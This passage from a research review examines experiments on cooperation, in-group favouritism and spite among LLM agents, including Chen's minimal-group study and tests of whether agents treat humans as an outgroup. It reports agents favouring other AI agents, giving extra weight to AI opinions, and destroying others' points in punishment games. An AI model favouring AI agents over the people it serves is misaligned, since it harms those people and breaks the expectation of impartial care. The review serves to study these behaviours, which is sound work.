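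For each move, the model received the history of the latest match and a strategic plan. Every five rounds, it drafted a new plan using the full record of its own past matches, criticised the draft and revised it. Through this plan, an agent's experience with earlier opponents could influence its opening move against a new one.

In the first round of each match, the prompt described the opponent as "Player unknown from Group unknown". Tonini and Galke measured how often agents cooperated in these rounds and called this one-shot cooperation, which they define as cooperation without any prospect of future encounters. But their agents knew the match could continue, so the measure is closer to the opening-round cooperation in Pal and colleagues' repeated games, where a selfish player can have good reason to cooperate.

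### Cooperation by model and condition

The ranges in brackets are the 95% confidence intervals that Tonini and Galke report.

| Model and measure | Repeated interaction | Group competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, all rounds | 22% (20–23) | 23% (20–25) | 32% (29–34) |
| Qwen3, first meetings | 27% (20–34) | 26% (16–35) | 39% (31–47) |
| Phi-4, all rounds | 21% (18–24) | 13% (11–16) | 43% (40–46) |
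| Phi-4, first meetings | 29% (22–37) | 29% (19–38) | 43% (35–51) |
| Cogito, all rounds | 50% (48–53) | 59% (56–62) | 55% (52–57) |
| Cogito, first meetings | 61% (53–69) | 71% (62–81) | 65% (58–73) |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most when the tournament combined both mechanisms. Cogito cooperated most under group competition alone, including at first meetings, even though every opponent in that condition belonged to the rival team.

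Tonini and Galke suggest that Cogito didn't understand the game well. After each match they asked the models about the rules, the state of play and the opponent's behaviour, and Cogito answered less accurately than the other two. Poor understanding could plausibly explain Cogito's results, but so could a preference for "action_a", which was the cooperative choice and came first in the printed rules. Cogito's first-meeting peak may also be noise, since its three intervals overlap. Still, setting Cogito aside after seeing its results would leave only two models in support of the hypothesis.

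The intervals are probably too narrow, because agents in a tournament influence one another and carry plans from match to match, and each condition had only five tournaments. For first meetings, the intervals are about as wide as they would be if all the opening moves in a condition (150, or 90 under group competition) were independent. Even if the moves were independent, Qwen3's rise from 27% to 39% would be only a little over two standard errors. Phi-4's cooperation over all rounds rose by 22 percentage points, which is harder to dismiss.

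A higher rate in the combined condition also doesn't show super-additivity, which requires comparing the combined effect with the sum of the separate effects. That would take a fourth condition with neither mechanism. If x is the first-meeting cooperation rate in that missing condition, Qwen3's result is super-additive when

0.39 − x > (0.27 − x) + (0.26 − x),

or when x is above 0.14. For Phi-4 the threshold is 0.15. The missing rates could well be that high, but nobody measured them.

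The conditions don't separate the mechanisms cleanly either. Efferson and colleagues' group-competition simulations used one-shot games, whereas Tonini and Galke's agents could play repeated rounds with rivals even in the group-competition condition. The combined condition therefore added team-mates to a game that already had repetition and rivalry, and it also changed the goal in the prompt. Since no strategies reproduced or died out, the tournament tests how models respond to a competitive setting, not how cooperation evolves.

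### Loyalty to a team or cooperation with strangers

Tonini and Galke report that agents, especially Phi-4, cooperated more with team-mates than with rivals, and that cooperation with team-mates accounts for most of the increase in the combined condition. Group competition had no matches between team-mates, so adding some could raise the average even if agents treated rivals exactly as before. If two-fifths of Qwen3's rounds in the combined condition were against team-mates, and it still cooperated with rivals 23% of the time, it would reach its overall rate by cooperating with team-mates about 46% of the time. Phi-4 would need to cooperate with team-mates about 88% of the time to reach its own overall rate.

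First meetings are harder to interpret, because an agent that doesn't know its opponent's team can't favour its own. But the opponent might be a team-mate, and in the combined condition the chance was two in five. Suppose an agent wants only to add to its team's points and expects an unknown opponent to cooperate with probability q. Cooperating with a team-mate adds 1 point to the team's total if the team-mate cooperates and 3 if it defects, or 3 − 2q on average. Cooperating with a rival costs the team 2 points if the rival cooperates and 1 if it defects, or 1 + q on average. In a single round, cooperation is better when

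0.4(3 − 2q) > 0.6(1 + q),

which simplifies to q < 3/7, or about 43%. Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated at first meetings 39% and 43% of the time in this condition, so an agent that cared only about its team could reasonably have cooperated with an unknown opponent. (If it cared about its team's lead over the other team, it should have defected, because each act of cooperation with a rival reduces that lead by 5 points.) Under group competition alone, an agent maximising its team's points in a single round should always defect, because every opponent is a rival.

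Group competition is therefore the better test of cooperation with outsiders. It didn't make Qwen3 or Phi-4 more cooperative with strangers from the other team. Qwen3 cooperated at first meetings 26% of the time with group competition and 27% with repeated interaction alone, and Phi-4 cooperated 29% of the time in both conditions. Cogito's rate was 10 points higher with group competition, but the intervals overlap.

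The data are therefore evidence of loyalty within a team for Phi-4 and Qwen3, and of somewhat more cooperation with unknown opponents who may be team-mates, but not of a general increase in cooperation with strangers. Testing for a general increase would require matches of exactly one round, the same goal in every condition, and opponents whose team the agent knows, as in Papua New Guinea. Experiments on favouritism between arbitrary groups come closer to this design because they vary the counterparty's label.

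Running every agent on the same model also limits the result. A prompt that makes the model more cooperative changes both players at once, and each then notes in its plans that its opponent is more cooperative. The tournament therefore can't show whether Phi-4 would keep cooperating if its team-mate ran on a model that defected.

### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have published a replication of the tournament with 2026 models. *The Energy Society* (2026), which introduces a simulation of agents under survival pressure, cites the tournament as evidence that competition between groups is "essential" for maintaining cooperation. That claim is too strong, because Cogito cooperated at 61% of first meetings without any teams. *The Energy Society* also cites work by Ma and colleagues in which competitive survival pressure made debating agents overly competitive and worse at the task.

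Affonso found that cooperation varied widely between models and generations, so the original three models are also a narrow basis for predicting what newer ones would do.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also studied selection in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three group dilemmas, including a public goods game, under either a selfish or a collective instruction, and then to turn those strategies into code. In simulations with 512 users, each user could copy the model and instruction of someone whose agent had earned more. In larger groups, selfish instructions came to dominate and the agents' combined earnings were low.

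Chance differences between groups can help cooperators, because those in a group with many cooperators may earn more than defectors in a group with few. These differences shrink as groups grow. If half the population cooperates, the share of cooperators has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across random groups of four, but only about 6 across groups of 64, the larger size in the simulations by Willis and colleagues. Efferson and colleagues identified this similarity between large groups as one of the problems for competition between groups. The groups that Willis and colleagues simulated form at random and never compete as teams, so it remains unknown whether rivalry would make these newer models more cooperative.

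## Favouritism between arbitrary groups

People tend to treat members of their own group better than outsiders, even when the group is only a few minutes old. The standard demonstration is the minimal-group experiment, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues developed around 1970. Experimenters assign people to two groups at random, often while pretending to sort them by something trivial, such as taste in paintings. Each participant then divides points or money between two other people, knowing only each person's code number and group. On average, participants give more to members of their own group, though they also care about fairness.

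In this set-up, participants can't give anything to themselves, which should keep hopes of a returned favour out of the decision. Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015) explain in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* that this is meant to separate preferences about who does well from beliefs about how others will behave. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, someone who cooperates only with their own group may care more about its members, or may just expect them to cooperate too.

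Participants can also favour their side in different ways. For example, a participant might choose between giving 19 points to a member of their own group and 25 to an outsider, 13 to each, or 7 to the in-group member and 1 to the outsider. The first option is best for both recipients. The last puts the in-group member furthest ahead, but gives that member 12 fewer points than the first. Everett and colleagues list three main strategies that people use, which are maximising the joint total, maximising their own group's total, and maximising their own group's lead over the other.

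An agent that deals with strangers will often see a label, such as the company that owns the other agent or the model it runs on. Minimal-group experiments can show how a label affects the treatment of a stranger. Tonini and Galke's tournament couldn't show this, because its agents didn't know an opponent's team at the first meeting.

### Eight agents and ten rounds

Yujiao Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, a preprint from October 2026. In the main runs, eight agents belong to two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. The program adds each allocation to the logs of the agents involved, with everyone's group beside their name. By the end, an agent's log holds about thirty entries.

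Chen then gave each agent a series of one-shot allocations between two candidates. Each was a separate call to the model with no memory of the others. The conditions came in pairs that differed in one respect, such as whether the agent saw its log or whether the candidates' labels appeared. Favouritism is the number of points for the in-group candidate minus the number for the out-group candidate, so it runs from −10 to 10. Two differences do most of the work:

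label effect = favouritism with labels but no history − favouritism with neither

history effect = favouritism with labels and history − favouritism with labels but no history

An agent with neither labels nor history can't tell which candidate is on its side, so its favouritism should be close to zero. Adding the effects of labels and history therefore gives roughly the favouritism of an agent that has both.

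### What happens when giving has a cost

According to Chen, every published minimal-group study of language models had copied Tajfel's rule that the person dividing the points gets none. Chen ran the experiment both with this rule and with an option to keep some or all of the points. When GPT-4.1 Mini could keep points, the label effect fell from 6.23 points to 1.84 and the history effect rose from 0.42 to 3.77. The table shows both effects for twelve of the eighteen models.

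| Model | Label effect, no cost | Label effect, with cost | History effect, no cost | History effect, with cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.55 | 0.31 | −1.26 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.80 | 1.81 | 1.78 | 2.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.99 | 1.91 | 3.01 | 8.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.68 | 2.24 | 4.70 | 5.10 |
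| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 | 5.29 | 7.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |

Among the OpenAI models with a sizeable label effect, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2. For eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models, the history effect with a cost was between about 3.5 and 8 points.

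History often appeared not to matter in the costless version because the label had already pushed favouritism close to its maximum. GPT-5.6 Terra's label effect was 9.57, and history added the full 0.43 that remained. GPT-4.1 Mini had more than 3 points of room left, so a ceiling explains its small history effect much less well. o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol had large history effects even in the costless version.

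The drop in the label effect also looks larger in points than as a share of what agents gave, because an agent that keeps more points has fewer left to divide unequally. In a test of different prompts, GPT-4.1 Mini kept about four points and favoured its own side by about 2.6. It gave roughly 4.3 points to the in-group candidate and 1.7 to the other, so the in-group candidate got about 72% of what it gave away. Chen calls this an almost even division, which seems wrong. When giving did not reduce the agent's own points, the difference was 6.23 points and the in-group candidate got about 81%. The label therefore still matters when giving does reduce the agent's own points, though it shifts fewer points between the candidates.

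The prompt's wording affected the splits even when the rules stayed the same. In the version where the agent had no stake in the division, the prompt included the statement "you receive nothing either way". When Chen deleted it, the share of all-or-nothing splits fell from more than half to 25%. With an option to keep points, the share fell to zero. A model that reads about two named groups and a division of points in which it has no stake may well recognise a famous psychology experiment and act it out.

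A selfish player in the costly version would keep all ten points. Without a history, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 on average, depending on the model. With a history, all but GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-6 Astra kept 2.8 or fewer. So agents became more generous after ten rounds together, but outsiders did not gain from this in the more partial models. Terra's two effects add up to 10, so it gave everything to the in-group candidate and nothing to the other.

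### Strangers with a familiar label

In the test closest to a one-off encounter, the agent had never met the candidates. It learned from a single line in the log that two newcomers, one from each group, had joined and had not yet interacted with anyone. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the history effect was 3.49 points for these strangers, almost as large as the 3.77 for familiar agents. How a stranger is treated can therefore depend largely on how other agents with the same label behaved.

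The effect grew with the number of rounds in the log. Luna and Terra were close to their maximum after two rounds, and GPT-5.4, Sol and o4-mini were close to theirs after five. Several other models were still becoming more partial after ten or twenty rounds. An agent may start judging strangers by their group label after very little experience of the group.

Hiding the labels doesn't conceal an agent's group if others can still recognise its name, since the log records everyone's group. To test this, Chen gave the candidates new names. With labels hidden, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, and from 6.58 to 0.11 in Claude Haiku 4.5. With labels visible, new names made little or no difference on most models.

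A shared group label helps a newcomer against a newcomer from another group, but much less against an established partner. In a later experiment, agents that had joined a new group got about 1 point from its members, compared with about 9 for established members, on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Honest new sellers face a similar problem in markets that run on reputation.

### Changing what the group did

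GPT-6 Astra gave five points to each candidate in 590 of 592 replies in the main experiment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also divided points evenly. These results do not establish that the agents are impartial, because each agent's history came from the behaviour of other agents like it. If every agent starts with an even split, the history contains only even splits, and an agent that copies its group will keep splitting evenly.

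Chen tested this by writing the histories instead of letting agents produce them. In the first script, each group favoured itself. In the second, everyone split evenly, and in the third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In the fourth, groups generally favoured themselves, but the two candidates did the opposite. The in-group candidate had always given the agent 0 to 2 points out of 10, and the out-group candidate had always given it 8 to 10. The table shows favouritism under each script when giving left the agent with less and the labels were hidden.

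| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4o | 5.77 | 0.47 | −5.28 | −1.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.23 | 1.18 | −8.10 | −5.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
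| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Every model treated the two groups almost equally after a history of equal treatment, and favoured the other group after seeing its own group do so. This reversal is good evidence that the agents aren't simply repeating the findings of the minimal-group literature, because a model doing that would favour its own group regardless of the history.

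Astra and Sonnet favoured their own group by more than 5 points when they saw groups that favoured themselves. Their even splits in the main experiment therefore show only their starting behaviour, and can't be assumed to hold in a population where groups already favour themselves. Opus 5.5, by contrast, copied generosity towards the other group but barely copied favouritism towards its own.

In the fourth script, eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the stingy insider. Showing the labels moved some mid-range models back towards their own group. GPT-4o, for example, went from −1.27 to 1.4.

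Chen describes this last result as individual reputation overriding the group. But the candidates had behaved well or badly towards the agent itself, so rewarding the outsider is closer to direct reciprocity. A counterparty met for the first time has at most a record of how it treated others, and the experiment doesn't show whether such a record would outweigh a group label.

### Copying the group or repaying it

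Chen concludes that agents favour their group because they conform to what they have seen it do. An agent that only returned favours would behave similarly in many of these tests, because when groups favour themselves, its own group has usually treated it better. When agents in a later experiment turned down a free chance to join another group, they mostly cited reciprocity, saying for example that members had "consistently reciprocated my support".

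Two other results are hard to explain as reciprocity. In one version of the first script, the log contained only what the agent had given, so the agent had no favours to repay. Thirteen of the fifteen OpenAI models still favoured their group by at least 4.5 points. On fourteen of the fifteen models, agents that had moved to a new group favoured strangers with the new label over strangers with the old one, even though the agents had spent ten rounds among members of the old group.

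A language model that reads a log in which it always favoured Blue may go on favouring Blue because it tends to continue patterns in its prompt, which isn't quite conformity to a group either. Astra scored only 0.23 in the test with such a log, compared with 4.96 when it saw only what others had done, so conformity describes Astra's behaviour much better than that of some other models.

*Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* reports experiments in which people in minimal groups learned, by interacting over time, to favour the in-group in some conditions and the out-group in others.

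### Betrayal and repair

Chen also tested how an agent responds to being targeted by its own group. After ten ordinary rounds, two named members of the group targeted the agent for five rounds while the other members went along with it. The agent then divided points again and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly it identified with each group.

On all fifteen OpenAI models, agents switched from identifying more with their own group to identifying more with the other one. On twelve, they also gave much less to members of their own group who had not taken part. With Terra, favouritism towards these members fell by 8.8 points. Agents mostly kept the points for themselves, 8 or 9 of the 10, rather than giving them to the other group. When an agent later had to divide points between one of its persecutors and an uninvolved outsider, it gave the persecutor almost nothing.

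Persecution by the other group had no consistent effect on favouritism. It increased GPT-4o's partiality to its own group by 2.4 points and reduced GPT-5.1's by 2.0.

Chen then tried three ways of repairing the damage after betrayal: the persecutors apologised, they returned the points they had taken, or the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. The reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 models. Fifteen rounds after the betrayal ended, Terra favoured its group by 2.3 points with no attempt at repair, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after restitution and 9.3 after a reprimand. None of the three made the models much more forgiving of the persecutors, and the stronger models still gave them about zero.

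These results fit the conformity account, because a reprimand shows the agent that the group disapproves of what happened, whereas restitution only changes what two members did. If the result holds up, a platform could do more to restore trust by publicly condemning a dishonest seller than by making the seller refund the victim. The four repair conditions ran as separate batches with six societies each, so differences between batches may have affected the comparison.

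The allocations are better evidence than the questionnaire answers, because agents didn't always do what they said they would. Chen added a neutral third group and had the other original group persecute the agent's group. None of the GPT-4.1 or Astra agents said they would leave, but all of them did when they were actually able to leave by giving up 3 points out of 10.

One member's misconduct had a narrower effect than betrayal. If an agent in the group was caught cheating in a tournament, other agents usually gave it nothing but treated the rest of the group almost exactly as before. An agent's conduct seems to change how others treat its whole group only when they see that conduct as something the group does or accepts.

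### Small samples and one-word changes

The study covers about 4,400 societies and 3.3 million calls to models. But agents in the same society share a history, so Chen treats each society as one observation, and each condition has only four to eight societies per model. That is enough to detect Terra's history effect of 7.75 (95% interval 7.41 to 8.09), but it is much weaker support for small differences between models.

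Wording is a bigger problem. In the costly version, rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced GPT-4.1 Mini's history effect from 3.77 to −0.10 and GPT-4o's from 2.45 to 0.58. The study's best-known numbers therefore come from a model whose effect disappears under another reasonable prompt. Nine stronger models kept a history effect of more than 2 points with all four wordings Chen tried, so their results are more reliable. In the costless version, replacing "group" with "team" raised the label effect to its maximum on GPT-5.4 and Terra.

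When agents started with different amounts of wealth, showing those amounts next to their names reduced GPT-4.1 Mini's favouritism from 6.7 points to 4.0. In a real market, agents would see prices, ratings and product descriptions as well as labels, and any of these could have a similar effect.

The points are also worth nothing outside the prompt. Human experiments can put real money at stake. In *Altruistic behavior in cohesive social groups*, for example, experimenters assigned people to arbitrary "Yellow" and "Blue" groups and let them keep whatever they didn't give to an anonymous partner. A language model only reads that giving leaves it with fewer points. Models respond strongly to that description, so it is still useful to distinguish giving that reduces their own points from giving that doesn't, but the difference isn't evidence about how they would spend an owner's money.

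The paper has one author, and nobody has independently replicated it yet. Fifteen of the eighteen models tested come from OpenAI, and Chen repeated only six of the tests on the Claude models. The reversal under scripted histories is the most convincing result because it appeared in all eighteen models. The claim about public reprimands needs more testing before anyone designs a platform around it.

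### When the other group is human

Unlike "human" and "AI", the labels in these experiments had no meaning. An agent that sides with other AI agents against people would be a more serious concern than one that prefers Blue to Gold.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, divided 64 agents into two groups and had each agent choose among thirteen ways of splitting points between two recipients. The options ranged from favouring one recipient to favouring the other, with the fairest in the middle. Three versions of the list varied how much an outsider lost for each point an insider gained. They compared how agents split points between an insider and an outsider with a baseline in which both recipients belonged to the same group.

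When both groups were agents, choices shifted towards the insider in all three versions. The shift disappeared when the prompt described the other group as all human, and agents chose from the middle of the list much as they did within a single group. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn group bias from human writing and separately learn a norm of treating people well, which restrains the bias when the other party appears to be human.

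This restraint depends on the agent believing that the other side is human. Wang and colleagues found that bias could return when agents were unsure. Online, an agent usually has no reliable way to check, and people increasingly deal through software that looks like another agent. A person could therefore lose this protection without anyone intending it.

Agents in the experiment gave up nothing when they allocated points, a setup that exaggerated label effects in Chen's tests. Agents that could keep points might favour other agents much less, which would leave little bias for the human label to remove. Chen didn't test human labels, so it is also unclear whether agents would copy a history in which AI agents favoured one another over people.

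Experiments on opinions give partial support for such favouritism. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave twelve open models questions with one right answer and showed them seven other participants who all gave the same wrong one. When the participants were unlabelled, models abandoned their own answer for the wrong one 13.3% of the time. The rate fell to 4.2% when the seven were labelled as members of an arbitrary other group, but only to 11.8% when they were labelled as human, a drop that could be due to chance. It rose to 17.4% when they were labelled as fellow AI assistants. The models therefore gave extra weight to AI opinions, but didn't discount human opinions as they did those of the arbitrary group.

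Soffer and colleagues point out that models may have assumed that the unlabelled participants were human, in which case adding the label would change little. They also found that asking models to reason first suppressed most of the group effects. Reasoning doesn't seem to protect against favouritism in sharing, since the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini had history effects of 7.21 and 5.68 in Chen's costly version. Reasoning can correct an answer to a factual question because the answer can be wrong in a way that a division of spare points can't.

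### Model families as labels

A platform may unintentionally reveal which model each agent runs on, for example through agent names or message headers. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects teams of 9 to 25 agents from up to five families of open models, including Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS.

In one game, the team had to elect a leader with at least three-quarters of the votes. In the other, it had to vote members out until only a small group remained. Each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. All the agents won or lost together, and none gained or lost anything personally by becoming leader or being voted out, so none had a reason to support its own family.

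Del Giudice and colleagues recorded how often an agent's next vote matched the vote another agent had just sent it. They used a standard algorithm to divide the team into clusters of agents that agreed with each other, and measured how well the clusters matched the labels. The measure is near 0 if the clusters and labels are unrelated and 1 if they match exactly.

| What agents saw | Match with labels, leader election | Match with labels, voting members out |
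|---|---|---|
| No labels (compared with true families) | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled families | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

Agents followed the label they saw, even when it was false. Colours such as teal and coral had the same effect as the names of model families, so the reputation of particular models can't be the whole explanation. Similar writing styles can't be the whole explanation either, because agents from the same family didn't cluster without labels.

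On average, teams with labels took 30% more rounds and generated 55% more tokens (the pieces of text that models produce), and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The vote thresholds may explain this. With three families of three agents, electing a leader takes seven of the nine votes. If each family votes together, two families have only six, so the third can block the election. In the other game, removing one of nine agents takes six votes, so two families can unite to vote out the third. Once only those two remain, the next removal takes four of six votes, and each family has only three.

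Agents may cluster by label because it helps them coordinate, not because they care more about their own family. These games have no correct answer, so agents need some way to settle on the same choice, and the label is one of the few things that distinguish them. In the removal game, the target size equals the size of the smallest family, so "keep one family" is an obvious plan. The reason for the clustering matters less to someone running the team, because the labels made the team slower and less successful either way.

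Del Giudice and colleagues also had teams answer difficult science questions, with the elected leader's answer counting as the team's. True labels reduced the chance of a correct answer by about 10%. The researchers recommend hiding model families from the agents while keeping them available to the operator for routing and accountability. That seems sensible, provided agents can still see each other's individual records. Without those records, an agent can't reward an honest outsider, and the reputation mechanisms that work without groups also stop working.

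### Favouring insiders and harming outsiders

None of these results shows that agents want to damage another group. In Chen's allocations, agents could give an outsider nothing, but they couldn't take away points it already had.

Most minimal-group experiments on people also don't let participants reduce what an outsider already owns. Participants only divide points that neither recipient has yet. Someone who gives an insider 7 points and an outsider 1, when they could have given them 19 and 25, wastes a possible gain and may well be acting out of spite, but takes nothing from the outsider.

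Everett and colleagues describe a cleaner test, the intergroup prisoner's dilemma with maximising difference. Each player can keep their money or contribute it to one of two pools. A contribution to either pool gives every member of the player's group 1 unit. The first pool doesn't affect the other group, but a contribution to the second also takes 1 unit from each of that group's members. Someone who chooses the second pool must therefore want to hurt outsiders or to put their own group further ahead.

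*"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* reports that people in minimal groups rarely chose the pool that harmed the other group. Its explanation is that these groups have no shared past and no reason to feel threatened by each other or to think each other immoral. Real groups often have all of these. The result therefore shows that people can favour insiders without wanting to harm outsiders, but members of real groups may still want to harm them.

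In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) simulated societies of 20 agents for 500 turns with each of six small open models. On each turn, an agent met a randomly chosen partner and could compliment it, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise. Compliments and cooperation raised a trust score that ran from 0 to 1, and gossip and criticism lowered it. When group labels were visible, agents treated members of their own group better, and after 500 turns trust in insiders exceeded trust in outsiders by 0.014 to 0.100. When labels were hidden, the gap was close to zero.

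Negative actions were no more common overall when labels were visible. Lee warns that an audit that only counts types of action would therefore miss the bias, which lies in who receives each action. But outsiders may still have received a larger share of the gossip and criticism, so the unchanged total doesn't show that agents merely withheld kindness from them.

When Lee limited each agent to two offers of cooperation or alliance in every ten of its turns, the trust gap narrowed in all six models, from 0.100 to 0.062 in Qwen3. Theories of human conflict would predict that scarcity widens the gap. However, the limit itself may explain the result, because it reduced the number of valuable favours that agents could reserve for their own side.

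The clearest case in Chen's experiments of agents giving up points to act against another agent was within their own group. After a member was caught cheating, 96% to 100% of agents on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models gave up a point to publicly disavow the cheater. Claude Haiku 4.5 always did so, Sonnet 5.5 did so 12% of the time, and Opus 5.5 never did. The cheater lost standing but no points, and agents had a reason to condemn it that did not depend on it being an outsider.

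## Paying to reduce another's payoff

Disavowing a cheater takes no points away from the cheater, but in a money-burning game, a player gives up some of its own money to destroy another player's money. Economists use these games to look for spite, because a player who burns money gains nothing from it.

Suppose A and B hold 10 points each and will never meet again. A can give up 1 point to destroy 5 of B's, and B makes no decision. A finishes with 9 points if it does this and 10 if it doesn't, so a selfish A leaves B's points alone.

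A dislike of inequality doesn't lead A to burn either. In a widely used model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, a player who ends up with x while the other has y values the result at

x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0),

where α is how much the player minds being behind and β is how much it minds being ahead. Leaving B alone is worth 10 to A. Burning gives A 9 points and B 5, which is worth 9 − 4β. Burning costs A a point and creates a gap that wasn't there before, so A is worse off for any β from zero up.

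Now suppose A gains s from each point B loses, so that it values the result at x − sy. Burning is better when

9 − 5s > 10 − 10s,

or s > 0.2. The threshold is the price of destroying one point, so a lower price can reveal weaker spite. A player who simply wants to finish ahead behaves in the same way. If A adds r times its lead to its own points, burning is worth 9 + 4r and leaving B alone is worth 10, so A burns when r > 1/4. The game can't distinguish hostility from competitiveness.

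Only A can burn, which matters because if both players could, two players without any spite could destroy each other's points just because each expects the other to do it. If A expected B to burn, A would finish with 5 points and B with 9 if A did not burn, and both would have 4 if it did. An A that dislikes being behind would then burn if 4 > 5 − 4α, or α > 1/4.

### How people play

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) had people play in anonymous groups of four. Players first earned money by betting, and two of the four were arbitrarily given larger stakes and a gift. Each player then decided, once, whether to destroy other players' money, at a price of 0.02 to 0.25 units for each unit destroyed.

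About 62.5% of players paid to burn other players' earnings, and players lost an average of 48.7% of their earnings. The proportion who burned didn't depend on the price, though they destroyed less at a price of 0.25 than at lower prices. Confusion doesn't explain much of the burning, because when Zizzo and Oswald left out players who seemed to have misunderstood the game, 62.3% of the rest had burned. Among those who understood, an extra spoken explanation lowered the rate from 67% to 58%.

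The richest players lost the most, and players without gifts particularly targeted money that others had received as gifts, so the result isn't evidence of pure spite. Some burning was also pre-emptive. One player who had received a gift expected the others to attack and wrote, "So I fried them first". Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye* removed this motive by putting only one randomly chosen player's decision into effect. A player whose decision counted therefore had no attack to pre-empt. Almost half of the players still burned money, destroying about 23% of the others' earnings.

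Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, removed most of the inequality instead. Forty students earned money by rating magazine advertisements, with the same expected earnings for everyone, and could destroy up to 80 cents of a partner's money in each round. Destroying money cost them nothing, so even slight spite would be enough to motivate it. When partners could see who had caused a loss, players destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions. When the experiment also destroyed a random amount, which usually hid the partner's part in the loss, the rate rose to 39.4%.

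The obvious explanation for the difference is fear of retaliation. Destruction also jumped in the last round of both versions, when retaliation was no longer possible. But the same pairs played together for eight or ten rounds, and Abbink and Sadrieh acknowledge that some players may have destroyed their partner's money because they expected their partner to destroy theirs.

The game in *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009) is closer to the example above. Two players with equal money each decide once whether to pay to reduce the other's. Significantly more players paid when the other player might lose the money anyway. That risk gave them no strategic reason to destroy the money, so Abbink and Herrmann explain the increase by arguing that the risk made being nasty feel less wrong.

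*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) reviewed 95 studies of destructive behaviour and found that people destroyed money in about 30% of cases. In the 51 studies that used money-burning games or their equal-endowment version, destruction was more common in one-shot games and against outsiders, and less common when it had a cost. AI agents often deal with outsiders they will meet only once, and people in that position would be at their most destructive.

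### A missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a money-burning experiment with language-model agents as the players, though someone may have tested agents for spite or pre-emptive strikes under another name. This is a central gap, because the money-burning game is the simplest way to find out whether an agent would harm a stranger for no gain. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) used human players, who paid to destroy the earnings of others who had used a model.

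In Li and Shirado's second-party punishment game, the model and its partner each start with 100 points. The model gives away 50, which the experimenters double, and the partner gives nothing back, so the model has 50 points and the partner has 200. The model can then give up 6 points to take 30 from its partner, the same rate as in the example above, but here it has a grievance. Punishing leaves them with 44 and 170, which narrows the gap from 150 to 126. A model that dislikes being behind would punish if 24α > 6, or α > 1/4, and a model that wanted revenge might also punish. Because either motive could explain the high punishment rates of most models in this game, those rates are not evidence of spite.

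The refusals are more informative. A model with s above 0.2 should pay to punish whether or not it has a grievance, but GPT-4o and o1 rarely paid. If they understood the game, neither seems to have valued a partner's loss that highly. Both are old models, though, and their refusals are not evidence about the other models.

In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, Gemini agents also spent their own resources to destroy recipients' resources. But they knew something about the recipient's past behaviour and were competing to survive, so they could have been punishing a stingy agent or weakening a rival.

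Most of the remaining evidence comes from experiments on costly punishment, where players can pay to reduce other group members' payoffs after seeing what each contributed. Karakostas and colleagues left out experiments in which players could punish but not strike back at their punishers, because those experiments make it hard to separate a desire to harm from a desire to make people contribute. The same problem arises when the players are language models.

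### When punishment lowers contributions

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in a public goods game with punishment. Four agents stay together for ten rounds. Each round, every agent gets 20 tokens and can put some into a pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. After seeing the contributions, an agent can assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the others. A point costs the punisher 1 token and removes 3 from the target.

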